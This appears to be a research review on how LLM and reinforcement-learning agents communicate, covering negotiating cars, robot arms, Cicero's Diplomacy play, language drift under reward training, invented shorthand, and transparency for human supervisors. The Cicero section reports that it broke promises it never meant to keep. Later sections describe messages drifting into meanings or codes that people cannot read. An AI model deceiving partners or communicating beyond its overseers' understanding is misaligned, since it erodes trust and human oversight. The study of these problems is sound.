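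### More proposals per round

In CoLMDriver, each vehicle offers one plan per round. Huang and colleagues argue that this encourages deadlock, because two cars can each repeat that the other should yield. In CoLMIN, the language model generates several joint plans in each round, and an evaluator gives each plan $p$ a score:

$$S(p) = 0.5\,S_{\text{safety}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{consensus}}$$

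The negotiation ends when a plan scores at least 0.85. Otherwise the system feeds back suggestions and tries again, for up to three rounds. If the negotiation lasts long enough, a larger language model checks its history for vehicles that keep repeating a poor proposal. When no plan reaches the threshold, the vehicles use the best one. An investigator therefore cannot assume that everyone accepted the final plan in the log.

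Compared with a baseline, the share of negotiations that converged rose from 34 to 86 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.5 to 1.9. It isn't clear what counted as convergence. Huang and colleagues report average scores for the final plans of 0.93 for safety, 0.20 for efficiency and 0.85 for consensus, which combine to about 0.76. Either many of the plans were fallbacks, or the researchers used another criterion for convergence.

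The gain in driving was much smaller. Overall success rose from CoLMDriver's published 80 per cent to 81, or by about four points if CoLMDriver's true figure is 77. The clearest improvement was in lane changes. Huang and colleagues leave the rule-based method out of their tables, so their paper alone does not show how much negotiation adds to ordinary traffic rules.

Their negotiations took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.1 for the baseline, but the two cars in the merge had only four seconds. Vehicles either have to start negotiating much earlier or rely on the fast layer to keep them apart while they negotiate. In a merge test that included computing delays, CoLMIN's driving score fell by about 3 per cent and CoLMDriver's by 6 to 7 per cent.

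### Robot arms that have to revise impossible plans

Agents controlling two robot arms can agree on a sensible division of work that the arms cannot carry out, because one cannot reach an object or they would hit each other. In *RoCo*, Mandi, Jain and Song (2023) gave each arm a GPT-4 agent and let the agents discuss tasks such as making a sandwich or packing groceries. Each agent has information about what its own arm can do and observe. It ends every message by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan for all the agents, which it may do only after every agent has contributed.

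Software then checks, in order, that it can parse the plan's text, that each action suits the task and the robot, that the arms can reach the required positions, and that they would not collide there. If the task needs a detailed path, it also checks the points along the way. When a check fails, the reason goes into every agent's prompt and the agents discuss the plan again. Once a plan passes, a conventional motion planner calculates the movements of all the arms together.

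The researchers ran each of six tasks 20 times. In one comparison they withheld the reasons for failure but allowed twice as many rounds to compensate. They also tested a single GPT-4 planner that saw everything and received the same feedback.

| Task | Dialogue, no reasons given | Dialogue with feedback | Single planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pack groceries | 35% | 44% | 82% |
| Arrange cabinet | 70% | 75% | 90% |
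| Sweep floor | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Make sandwich | 35% | 80% | 96% |
| Sort cubes | 53% | 93% | 70% |
| Move rope | 45% | 65% | 50% |

Feedback helped most with the sandwich and the cubes. When one program could have all the information, a single planner did better than dialogue between agents on four of the six tasks. When sorting cubes, however, the planner made mistakes trying to satisfy every arm's constraints at once, while the separate agents found ways to help one another.

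Mandi and colleagues also had a physical robot arm sort blocks with a person. The pair succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected errors in the robot's descriptions and replies, and in 13 when the person left the errors alone. Most problems came from the object detector, and some ended with the robot picking up the wrong object. A person and a robot can therefore agree in clear English on which block to move, and the robot can still make a safe, feasible movement towards a different one.

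### Conversations without a referee

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes teams of three or more agents that did chores in a simulated home, such as finding food and drink for afternoon tea. The teams had no critic or planner to test their agreements. In each step, the agents exchanged messages and then acted. Separate calls to a language model produced each agent's messages and actions. Both prompts contained the same goal and history, but no rule required the messages and actions to match.

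The researchers found that these conversations went wrong in many ways. Agents repeated information and gave a teammate the same order twice. They also gave conflicting orders. One teammate told an agent to check the bathroom cabinet, and another told it to search the kitchen. Some agents passed their own jobs to others or ignored questions. One agent told a teammate that it would check the dishwasher, stove and microwave for a bottle of wine, but told another that it would search the bedroom and bathroom. Each message was easy to understand, but only someone who read both could see that the plans conflicted.

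More than half of the messages in a team without a leader involved giving instructions, correcting others or asking for help. Fewer than a tenth asked for guidance. Guo and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompts that made one agent the leader. The average number of steps needed to finish fell in all three of their main comparisons:

| Team | No leader | Appointed leader | Change | Reported p-value |
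|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | 103.0 | 92.9 | −9.8% | below 0.05 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 57.8 | 54.7 | −5.3% | 0.20 |
| One GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 | 81.1 | 73.3 | −9.6% | 0.08 |

Only the GPT-3.5 team's result is statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a leader will not make things worse. The paper's introduction mentions improvements of up to 30 per cent, far more than these comparisons show. In a smaller test that paired GPT-4 with two Llama 2 agents, the team became slower when GPT-4 led it.

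Letting GPT-4 agents elect and regularly replace a leader reduced the average to 49.2 steps, but they exchanged about two and a half times as much text as under an appointed leader. Agents can also agree for a false reason. In one election, an agent nominated a teammate for having been the first to suggest a search strategy, although no earlier message contained such a suggestion. When three human players took turns leading two GPT-4 agents, the teams finished faster and communicated more efficiently than under a GPT-4 leader.

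### Cicero wrote from its plans

In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then submit orders for their armies and fleets. Cicero tied its messages directly to its planned moves, a link that an ordinary chatbot lacks. It first chose a set of moves, and its language model then wrote messages conditioned on them. For example, if Cicero planned to send a fleet to Portugal, that plan was part of the model's input when it wrote to other players.

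In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. But Diplomacy players, unlike cars at a merge, compete for a single victory and can gain by breaking an agreement. *AI Deception* (2023) identified games in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and, playing as Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.

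Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, retested Cicero in 24 games with human players and measured how often each side broke its word. They compared each action that a player had promised with the orders the player finally submitted:

$$BC(a, A_{\text{final}}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \notin A_{\text{final}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the promised action and $A_{\text{final}}$ is the set of final orders. A result of 1 means a broken commitment. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to humans, compared with 1.2 per cent of human messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of messages between humans. But players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of each other's. They knew that a computer was taking part, which may have made them more suspicious.

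These findings do not clear Cicero of the earlier charge, because it may have broken some promises deliberately even if it broke few overall. The measurement is also rough, since a program had to extract the promised actions from ordinary English, and only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. The program could not assess promises that name no specific move, such as a promise of alliance. It also counted promises as broken when a player changed plans and failed to tell the other side. This can happen with cooperative agents too. If an agent describes its plan in a message and then changes the plan, the message is no longer accurate, even if the agent didn't mean to mislead.

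Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its negotiating skill does not seem to explain why. Human players took up 10.9 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 21.1 per cent of those from other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies could communicate and others could not. The most useful form of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than sending random old messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. The newer driving agents gained far more from negotiating, but they shared a goal, and the agreement directly controlled their planners.

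### When the same sentence means two actions

CoLMDriver's prompts show how agents can agree on a sentence but take it to mean different actions. The prompt for writing messages includes the rule "Merging cars slow down to yield to straight car," while under the prompt for turning the conversation into labels, a car that yields "should stop".

If the merging car in the earlier example had written "I will yield to you", its planner could have taken this to mean either slowing down or stopping. If it means slowing down, the car brakes to 6 metres per second and reaches the merge point after six seconds. If it means stopping, and the car brakes at the same rate, it stops after five seconds, 15 metres short of the merge point. The car moves the same way in both cases for the first two seconds, so neither the other cars nor a person watching could tell during that time which meaning it was using.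 If it stopped, a third car following 15 metres behind and slowing as the first meaning requires would reach it after six seconds, unless the third car's own sensors made it brake further.

CoLMDriver's critic deals with part of this problem. It sends one set of labels to the whole group, so the vehicles do not each interpret the conversation separately. The merging car would also broadcast its new waypoints for the next four seconds, and the last few would show it slowing almost to a halt, so the group could adjust. However, the shared interpretation may not match the intended meaning of the merging car's message. If stopping scores well enough, the critic would not flag it, and the log would contain a message about yielding but no clear reason why the car stopped. An investigator would need the labels and waypoints as well as the conversation to understand what happened.

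The shared labels also depend on a shared planner. In Liu and colleagues' system, the same training examples taught every car's planner how sharply to brake for SLOWER, although they point out that vehicles do not need a specific language model to join the conversation. Two manufacturers could agree on the label but train their planners to brake differently. Exchanging waypoints would reveal the difference, if each car then followed the waypoints it had sent.

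Physical checks cannot show that an action is the one the agents agreed on. RoCo's tests can reject a movement that would cause a collision, but they pass an arm that safely reaches for the wrong block. Physical checks are also little help in determining how long an agreement lasts. "I will let you go first" might apply to one car or to the whole queue behind it, and the first few seconds of waypoints would look the same either way.

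An explicit commitment can remove some of this uncertainty. Singh's public commitments can cover promises as well as claims. Instead of saying "I will yield", the merging car could promise to stay below 7 metres per second from 25 metres before the merge point until the main-road car has passed that point. Anyone with a record of the cars' positions could check this promise, however either model interpreted "yield". But the promise would take more than CoLMDriver's 18 words, and CoLMDriver's prompt forbids specific speeds. If the cars attached the figures as data instead, the sentence alone would again not explain what they did.

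The cars also need a way to cancel an agreement and confirm that the cancellation has arrived, because keeping a promise may be more dangerous than breaking it if, for example, a lorry comes up fast behind the merging car. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* that separate planning and verification software should keep control of anything critical to safety. The main-road car would then brake if the merging car pulled out early, whatever the two had agreed.

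## How training changes the language agents use

The word "yield" had two meanings in CoLMDriver because its designers wrote two conflicting prompts. Training can lead agents to use words in unusual senses even when designers make no such mistake, because the reward for finishing a task normally depends on what the agents do, not on the words they use to arrange it.

### Why team reward does not fix meaning

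Suppose a truck at some roadworks can see which side of an obstacle is clear, and tells the car behind it either "Pass on the left" or "Pass on the right". Both vehicles earn one point if the car gets past safely and nothing if it does not. Here are two pairs of vehicles after training:

| Clear side | English pair: message | English pair: car goes | Swapped pair: message | Swapped pair: car goes | Reward for either pair |
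|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Left | "Pass on the left" | Left | "Pass on the right" | Left | 1 |
| Right | "Pass on the right" | Right | "Pass on the left" | Right | 1 |

The swapped pair drives just as well, and its sentences are just as grammatical. But a human driver who received the same message would hit the obstacle, and an investigator reading the log would conclude that the car had disobeyed the truck.

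The two pairs also do equally well if they make mistakes. If the truck chooses the correct English word 90 per cent of the time and the car follows the English meaning 90 per cent of the time, the car passes safely when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. The rate stays the same if both reverse their habits but falls to 18 per cent if only one does, so a pair that has settled on the swap loses reward if only one vehicle goes back to English.

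Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the expected reward for this kind of game as

$$J = \sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\, I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m)\, R(o,a)$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability of a situation $o$, $I(m \mid o)$ is the probability that the sender responds to it with message $m$, and $E(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver responds to the message with action $a$. The reward $R(o,a)$ does not depend on $m$. Suppose the sender replaces each message $m$ with $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is any permutation of the vocabulary, and the receiver treats $\sigma(m)$ as it used to treat $m$. The sum still has the same terms, so $J$ is unchanged. With ten messages there are 3,628,800 such vocabularies, all with the same reward, so reward alone gives the agents no reason to prefer the English one.

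Agents that start out speaking English can drift away from it when trained on reward. Jacob and colleagues worked out when this happens in a game with two situations, two messages and two actions. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the sender uses the English word for the situation, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the receiver follows the word's English meaning. If the two add up to less than 1 at the start, training drives both to zero, so the two words completely swap meanings. For example, designers might train only the receiver on human instructions, so that it starts at 0.6 while the sender starts at 0.3. Training on reward then raises the pair's success rate from 46 to 100 per cent while reversing the meanings of the words.

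### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of language drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their agents played the same kind of two-picture guessing game as in the 2016 experiment with photographs, but the sender used English to describe cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One sender, after further training on reward, described a picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Researchers measure this drift by the log probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary text. A sender trained only to write captions averaged −8.6, and the sender quoted above averaged −442.

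In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe. For example, one sender wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Researchers can measure drift with a model that estimates how probable a message is for a given picture, or by counting the words the message shares with human captions. But an average score can hide the problem. The sender that sometimes used "tree" for the ground scored −8.8 on the picture-based measure, not far from the caption writer's −7.7.

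Pragmatic drift occurs when the listener infers something from the message that a person would not. In one test, the listener had to pick the right picture from two, and the sender wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. A human reader could only guess, but the listening network picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two networks had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or even a difference in brightness between the pictures. They estimate pragmatic drift by subtracting people's success rate from the success rate of the network trained with the sender. This requires human participants, whereas software can calculate the other measures.

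### A translation game that wore English away

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that tracked how an intermediate language changed during training. One network translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The researchers first trained both networks on translated talks, then trained them together on photo captions with a reward based only on the German. They withheld the correct English captions from this joint training and used them to check the intermediate English.

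BLEU scores both translations from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences each shares with a reference translation. The fluency reward in the table is the log probability of the English message under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The picture reward depends on how well a separate model can match the message to the photograph.

| Training | English message (BLEU) | German result (BLEU) |
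|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the talks | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German and picture rewards | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German and fluency rewards | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German, fluency and picture rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the networks were rewarded only for the German, their task score rose by eight points, but the score for their English fell by more than half. One pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English contained "child", although nothing in their training data linked the two words. The German network translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for child, so the mistake did not reduce the pair's reward.

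The fluency reward recovered much of the lost English, but mostly its grammar. Lee and colleagues counted how often the first network produced the words in the correct English sentence. The rate rose from 57 to 72 per cent for determiners such as "the", but barely moved for nouns, from 38 to 39 per cent, and fell for adjectives, from 32 to 21 per cent. In one example, a man in a black jacket became a man in a jacket, and the German sentence lost the colour as well. The language model rated messages trained only for fluency as slightly more like ordinary English than messages also trained with pictures, although the fluency-only messages were further from the correct translation. A fluent message can therefore be evidence only that the constraint on fluency is working.

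### Partners that understand what people cannot

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their senders on people, collecting 400 judgements for each. The table shows how often the listener picked the right picture when the two pictures were similar.

| How the sender learned | Network that trained with it | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward only, inventing its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
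| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used only to choose among its sentences | 83% | 86% |

A team that looked only at the middle column would choose the first sender, even though people who read its messages did no better than random guessing. Surprisingly, three of the senders that combined English captions with reward were harder for people to understand than the sender that had never practised the game. The penalty reduced this loss of clarity but did not eliminate it.

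The last sender did better because training could not alter its sentences. A caption model proposed 20 candidates, and the sender learned only which one to send. This works when some of the candidates suit the task, which is likely when they are cartoon captions and less likely when they come from a general-purpose model with no information about the situation.

Pragmatic drift can occur even with this arrangement. In a further test, the sender chose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner network identified the target 88 per cent of the time and people did so 92 per cent of the time. When the reward also trained both networks' vision systems, the partner's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent. Checking the messages for grammar or factual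 accuracy would not reveal this drift.

### What the remedies hold in place

The commonest remedy today is to penalize the sender for departing from a reference language model, usually a copy of itself from before the training. The sender then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid o)}$$

The first term is the expected reward. In the second, $\pi_\theta(m \mid o)$ is the probability that the sender, with its current settings $\theta$, writes message $m$ in situation $o$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid o)$ is the probability that the reference model would write it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for a given departure from the reference model. If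 it is too small, the words drift, and if it is too large, the sender learns little about the task.

Whether the penalty prevents the left–right swap depends on whether the reference model's input shows which side is clear. If it doesn't, the model gives each word a probability of one half, and a truck that always says the correct word has the same divergence, log 2 or about 0.69, as one that always says the opposite. If the input does show the road and the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, the correct truck's divergence is 0.11 and the swapped truck's is 2.30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the swapped truck would lose about 0.22 more points per message than the correct one. A fluent reference model without information about the road protects grammar much better than meaning, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues' fluency reward did.

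Visual grounding supplies some of the missing knowledge by rewarding messages that match a picture. In the translation game, it improved the English with every language model the researchers tried, and they saw no case like "punk" when they combined it with the fluency reward. The best combination scored 26.2, a point below the English the networks started with. The method needs a picture of whatever the message is about, so it suits "A van is coming" but not "I will let you go first". "Mike has a hat" would also pass, because it is true.

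Another approach mixes practice on the task with continued practice on human text. The labelling exercise in the 2016 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues was an early example. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, tested the approach in the translation game and found that it worked until about 150,000 training steps, when the English suddenly collapsed. Giving more weight to the human text delayed the collapse but lowered the task score. At the point of collapse, changes to the network that would improve its task performance began to conflict with changes that would improve its match with human text. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the talks and the photo captions, but do not claim to know the exact mechanism.

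Seeded iterated learning borrows from theories of how languages pass between generations. Training starts with a student that has learned from human text. A copy of it, the teacher, practises the task and then writes a set of messages, which the student learns to imitate. A copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. The student never trains on the reward directly, and the teacher's irregular habits tend to be hard to imitate from a limited sample. This avoided the late collapse, but the student never returns to human text, and it gave human translations a lower probability than the mixed method did. Lu and colleagues got the best English by letting the teacher practise on both the task and human text, although this combination still modelled human translations less well than mixed training alone. Imitation alone would probably not filter out a consistent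 swap of "left" and "right", because the swap is as regular as correct usage.

The remaining remedy gives one receiver several senders with different tasks. In Jacob and colleagues' small game, the second task reverses the first, as if an arrow marked the clear side of the road in one task and the blocked side in the other. If both senders start with the same habits, their initial effects on the receiver's interpretation cancel out. The senders then adapt to the receiver, which keeps the meanings it began with. Jacob and colleagues proved that this eliminates drift in the game as long as the receiver starts out better than chance. The proof needs that condition because a vocabulary with the meanings swapped would still earn full reward if everyone used it.

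They also tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network sends orders such as "attack with dragon" to an executor network that controls the units. Both networks first learned from 5,392 games that pairs of people played against rule-based opponents. The instructor could send only the 500 most common human orders, so its sentences could not become ungrammatical. The researchers then trained some instructor-executor pairs to win under the original rules. They trained others under three sets of rules at once, with a separate instructor for each set and a shared executor.

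Under the original rules, the executor from single-game training won 65.7 per cent of games with its own instructor and 48.4 per cent with an instructor that had learned only from people. The shared executor won 76.5 and 60.7 per cent respectively. It did better with the human-trained instructor, but its win rate still fell by 15.8 percentage points when the instructor changed, almost as much as the other executor's 17.3. Some of that drop may reflect weaker strategy, since the human-trained instructor had never been trained to win.

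A more direct check compared the unit named in an order with the unit the executor built. The mismatches, summed over all types of unit, came to 2.98 for single-game training and 1.98 for the shared executor, where faithful execution would give zero. The meaning of "swordman" drifted more than that of most words. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that built them when told to build swordmen won more often, whereas in the left–right game the swap does not affect reward.

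### Teaching human words from the start

The methods described so far are meant to preserve a language the agents already have. Agents that learn to act by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more reward, usually start without one. Two research groups have taught such agents human language alongside the task.

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, call their method LangGround. They first had LLM agents such as GPT-4 play the task through a text interface, and stored what each agent wrote along with its observation and action. The learning agents communicate with vectors of 256 numbers. In addition to the task reward, training pulls each vector towards the numerical representation, or embedding, of the sentence that an LLM agent wrote in the same situation:

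$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left[1 - \cos\left(c_t^i,\, c_h\right)\right]$$

$L_{RL}$ is the task error that training tries to reduce, $c_t^i$ is the vector that agent $i$ sends at time $t$, $c_h$ is the embedding of the stored sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the language part. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. To read a message, a person looks up the stored sentence with the nearest embedding.

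The reader therefore sees a translation, while the receiving agents act on an average of the vectors. Two slightly different vectors can translate to the same sentence but lead to different actions. In one published example, the prey was at (1,1), a position the researchers had left out of training, but the translated message gave its position as (1,0). The message's similarity score was 0.81, the same as for a message that gave the correct position.

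The researchers tested LangGround on a predator–prey task, in which agents with limited vision search a grid for a target, and a search-and-rescue task, in which agents with different abilities depend on one another's work. LangGround matched the best of five alternatives in the simpler predator–prey settings and finished search and rescue in fewer steps than any of them. The alternatives included silent agents and aeComm, whose agents learn messages from which a network can reconstruct what they observed. On a larger grid, the researchers also measured how similar LangGround's messages were to the LLM agents' in situations for which its agents had no sentences. The similarity was 0.67 when the agents had sentences for three quarters of all situations, but only 0.30 when they had sentences for half.

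Li and colleagues tested how well two trained agents cooperated in a team with an LLM agent they had never encountered. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Team | Predator–prey, sees neighbouring cells | Predator–prey, sees own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGround agents only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| LangGround with an LLM agent | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
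| aeComm with an LLM agent | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Silent agents with an LLM agent | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

In predator–prey, LangGround led aeComm by about two steps over 24 episodes, but its standard deviation was around five. aeComm did better in search and rescue, although its messages meant nothing in English. Li and colleagues attribute the uneven results to a trade-off between making messages useful for the task and making them understandable to outsiders, with training favoring the task more when it is harder. An LLM agent stood in for the human teammate, and no people took part.

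*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that communicate in words. A rule-based program describes what an agent can see in a language of 6 to 11 words per task, for example "Prey North East". While learning to act, each agent also learns to write these descriptions and to match them with observations. Supervised examples train the parts of the network that write and read words, so the permutation argument largely doesn't apply. A receiver gains nothing by reversing "north" and "south" if training on the examples keeps every sender using the usual meanings.

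The agents learned five tasks, with seven training runs for each method. They hunted prey in two simulated worlds, gathered coloured resources that needed one to three agents to collect, and moved to matching landmarks. In the fifth task, only an agent's partner knew its destination. The language-trained agents finished training with the best performance on all five tasks, ahead of silent agents and agents using three kinds of emergent code. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. Agents that learned the language but could not communicate also beat silent agents without language training, so some of the benefit came from learning to describe the world. Agents that broadcast their raw observations did worse than those that used the language, even though their messages left nothing out.

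One of the three codes was a version of LangGround. In one landmark task, agents using it did no better than agents that sent no messages. This is weak evidence against Li and colleagues' original system, because the version tested used four numbers per message instead of 256.

To test agents with new partners, Toquebiau and colleagues assembled teams of four, ranging from agents that had all trained together to agents from four separate training runs, and ran 25,000 episodes for each combination. The language-trained teams had the highest success rate in every combination, and their rate fell only moderately as teams became more mixed. The success rate of teams with emergent codes fell further. The version of LangGround in the test did about as badly as an ordinary emergent code, so training its vectors to be closer to English had not made them a language that agents from different runs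 could share.

The researchers also typed in messages themselves to test the agents' responses. An agent told of prey to the north became more likely to move north, and messages about the other directions mostly had the matching effect. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move west. This shows that the agents respond to the words in roughly the intended way, but no human participants worked with them or interpreted their messages. The language also covers only positions and colours, so the agents cannot use it to express an intention, a reason or an objection.

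*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* treats task performance, efficiency and human interpretability as a three-way trade-off. Its method compresses messages into discrete symbols and uses text from an LLM to align the symbols with human concepts, so people are again reading a translation rather than the messages the agents exchange.

### Shorthand among LLM agents

LLM agents start with a far better command of English than any of these systems, and most need no further training to cooperate. Pressure for short messages can still change how they write. A limit or penalty on length makes the reward depend on how the message is written, and favours abbreviations over full sentences.

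*GlossoGen* (2026) gave teams of LLM agents either 150 or 2,000 characters for their messages in a shared task. Each condition had ten runs of 15 rounds, and some teams could review their performance in a "postmortem" stage. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on English assigns the text a lower probability. Messages became less like English over the rounds when teams had both the 150-character limit and the postmortem. Those teams also succeeded more often, while teams with the same limit but no postmortem generally failed. CoopReflect's agents settled on "hold" and "go" after similar debriefings. Perplexity does not distinguish a terse phrase that anyone could follow from a private code, so these results do not show how much harder the messages became for people to understand.

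*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by including a receiver that did not know the sender was using a special language. GPT agents described pictures to each other, and some were explicitly told to develop an efficient language. With descriptions of about ten characters, those agents identified flags correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents using ordinary language. They coined new words at every length limit, whereas agents using ordinary language did so only when restricted to a single word.

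Agents also need a way to remember their shorthand. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents invented a code from nothing. Agents with a private notebook coordinated most reliably, scoring 0.867 with 25 possible signals, because they could record what each signal meant. Agents that relied on recent history did worse as the vocabulary grew. Investigators could use such a notebook as a dictionary if the system's operators keep it and its entries match how the agents use the signals.

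Selection can favour compact notation. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes symbolic languages selected for how many correct answers they yield per token. These languages omit narrative text but keep short operators, labels for subgoals and marks that show a step has passed a check. A symbol stays in use if it keeps leading the models to correct answers, whether or not people find it meaningful. The languages still draw heavily on mathematics and ordinary abbreviations, so a specialist might recognise much of the notation.

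Length pressure may also act during training, before the agents interact. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that models overuse constructions that are shorter than equivalent alternatives, and treats this as circumstantial evidence for such pressure. An experiment designed to test the cause varies a length penalty together with the KL penalty. Each item offers two ways to say the same thing, one a known number of tokens shorter than the other. People choose between such forms according to context, so a model that always chose the shorter one would have moved away from human usage even if each sentence was correct.

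LLM agents may not develop shorthand unless something pushes them to. When two people play a game in which they repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other, they settle on short labels that suit that partner. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents that could process images and text played the same kind of game and kept giving full descriptions. The wording they shared with a partner was sometimes more than 30 tokens long, while the human equivalent was rarely longer than seven. The agents needed few turns because each turn contained so much detail. Someone who started reading their log in the middle could understand a description without having read the earlier ones, but would have much more text to read.

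## What human team members can follow while the agents work

People who share a task with agents have to understand the agents' messages while there is still time to act on them. In the overtaking example, suppose a person is driving the oncoming van and sees the car's messages on a dashboard screen. The driver has a few seconds to decide whether to slow down. A remote operator watches the car along with many other vehicles and can stop it. A cyclist waiting behind the car can't control it but could be hurt if the overtaking goes wrong.

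### A team-mate, a supervisor and a bystander

The van driver is a team-mate, who receives messages from the agents and sends messages back. The operator is a supervisor, who watches and can intervene. The cyclist is a bystander, who has no part in the task but has to live with the outcome. Each needs a different report of the same manoeuvre:

| Content | Team-mate | Supervisor | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
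| Current state | Whatever affects the next joint step | What each vehicle is doing | Whether the car is about to move |
| Intention | What the car will do next | The whole plan and when it starts | Where the car will go |
| Reason | Only if the driver might refuse | Enough to judge whether to override the plan | Can usually wait |
| Uncertainty | Anything that changes what the driver should do | What the agents are unsure of, and how unsure | A plain warning to keep clear |
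| Request | What the driver should do, with a way to answer | Any decision the agents cannot settle | One short instruction |
| Length and timing | About a dozen words, immediately | A few lines, while the plan can still be stopped | A few words or a sign, before the car moves |

Adults read roughly four words a second, so the message "I will pull out after you pass, so keep your speed" takes almost three seconds to read. A van at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 40 metres in that time. A message at CoLMDriver's 18-word limit would take four and a half seconds to read, which is longer than the two cars in the merge had before they met.

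A supervisor has time to read more if the agents wait longer before acting on a plan. If a car will pull out in 20 seconds, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to read the report and 3 more to decide and press a button, the report has to arrive within 7 seconds. The supervisor has more time to respond if the agents say early what they are trying to do. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes a robot that generates a picture of the finished arrangement before it moves anything, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding at the start.

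Familiar words matter most for the cyclist, who has had no training and cannot ask questions. But the cyclist still has to see or hear the message and know the language.

### Three levels of transparency

Research on what supervisors need to know predates LLM agents. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model sorts the information an agent can show its operator into three levels. It builds on an older theory that divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of a changing situation, into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next.

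At the first level, the operator learns the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the car behind the truck, the message could be "Waiting; will overtake when the lane is clear." The second level adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as the van in the opposite lane. The third adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are.

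Chen and colleagues think the levels of transparency can be independent, unlike the levels of awareness in the older theory, where each depends on the one below. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Because more information takes more reading, Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise unless the display processes some of the information, for example by calculating the chance of success.

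The three levels describe information that goes from the agent to the person, so they leave out requests. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), therefore extends the model to communication in both directions. In its example, an agent explains that its plan takes three constraints into account, and the operator, who has other information, tells it to ignore one of them.

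### Why more trust can be a bad result

Chen and colleagues want people's trust in agents to match the agents' reliability, so that operators accept sound plans and override bad ones. They explicitly do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less, so higher trust alone doesn't show that the agents' reports are working.

Suppose the agents propose 100 overtaking plans, of which 90 are safe. An operator who accepts every plan makes the right decision 90 times. A second operator studies the agents' reasons and forecasts, stops 8 of the 10 unsafe plans, and mistakenly stops 5 safe ones. This operator trusts the agents less but makes the right decision 93 times.

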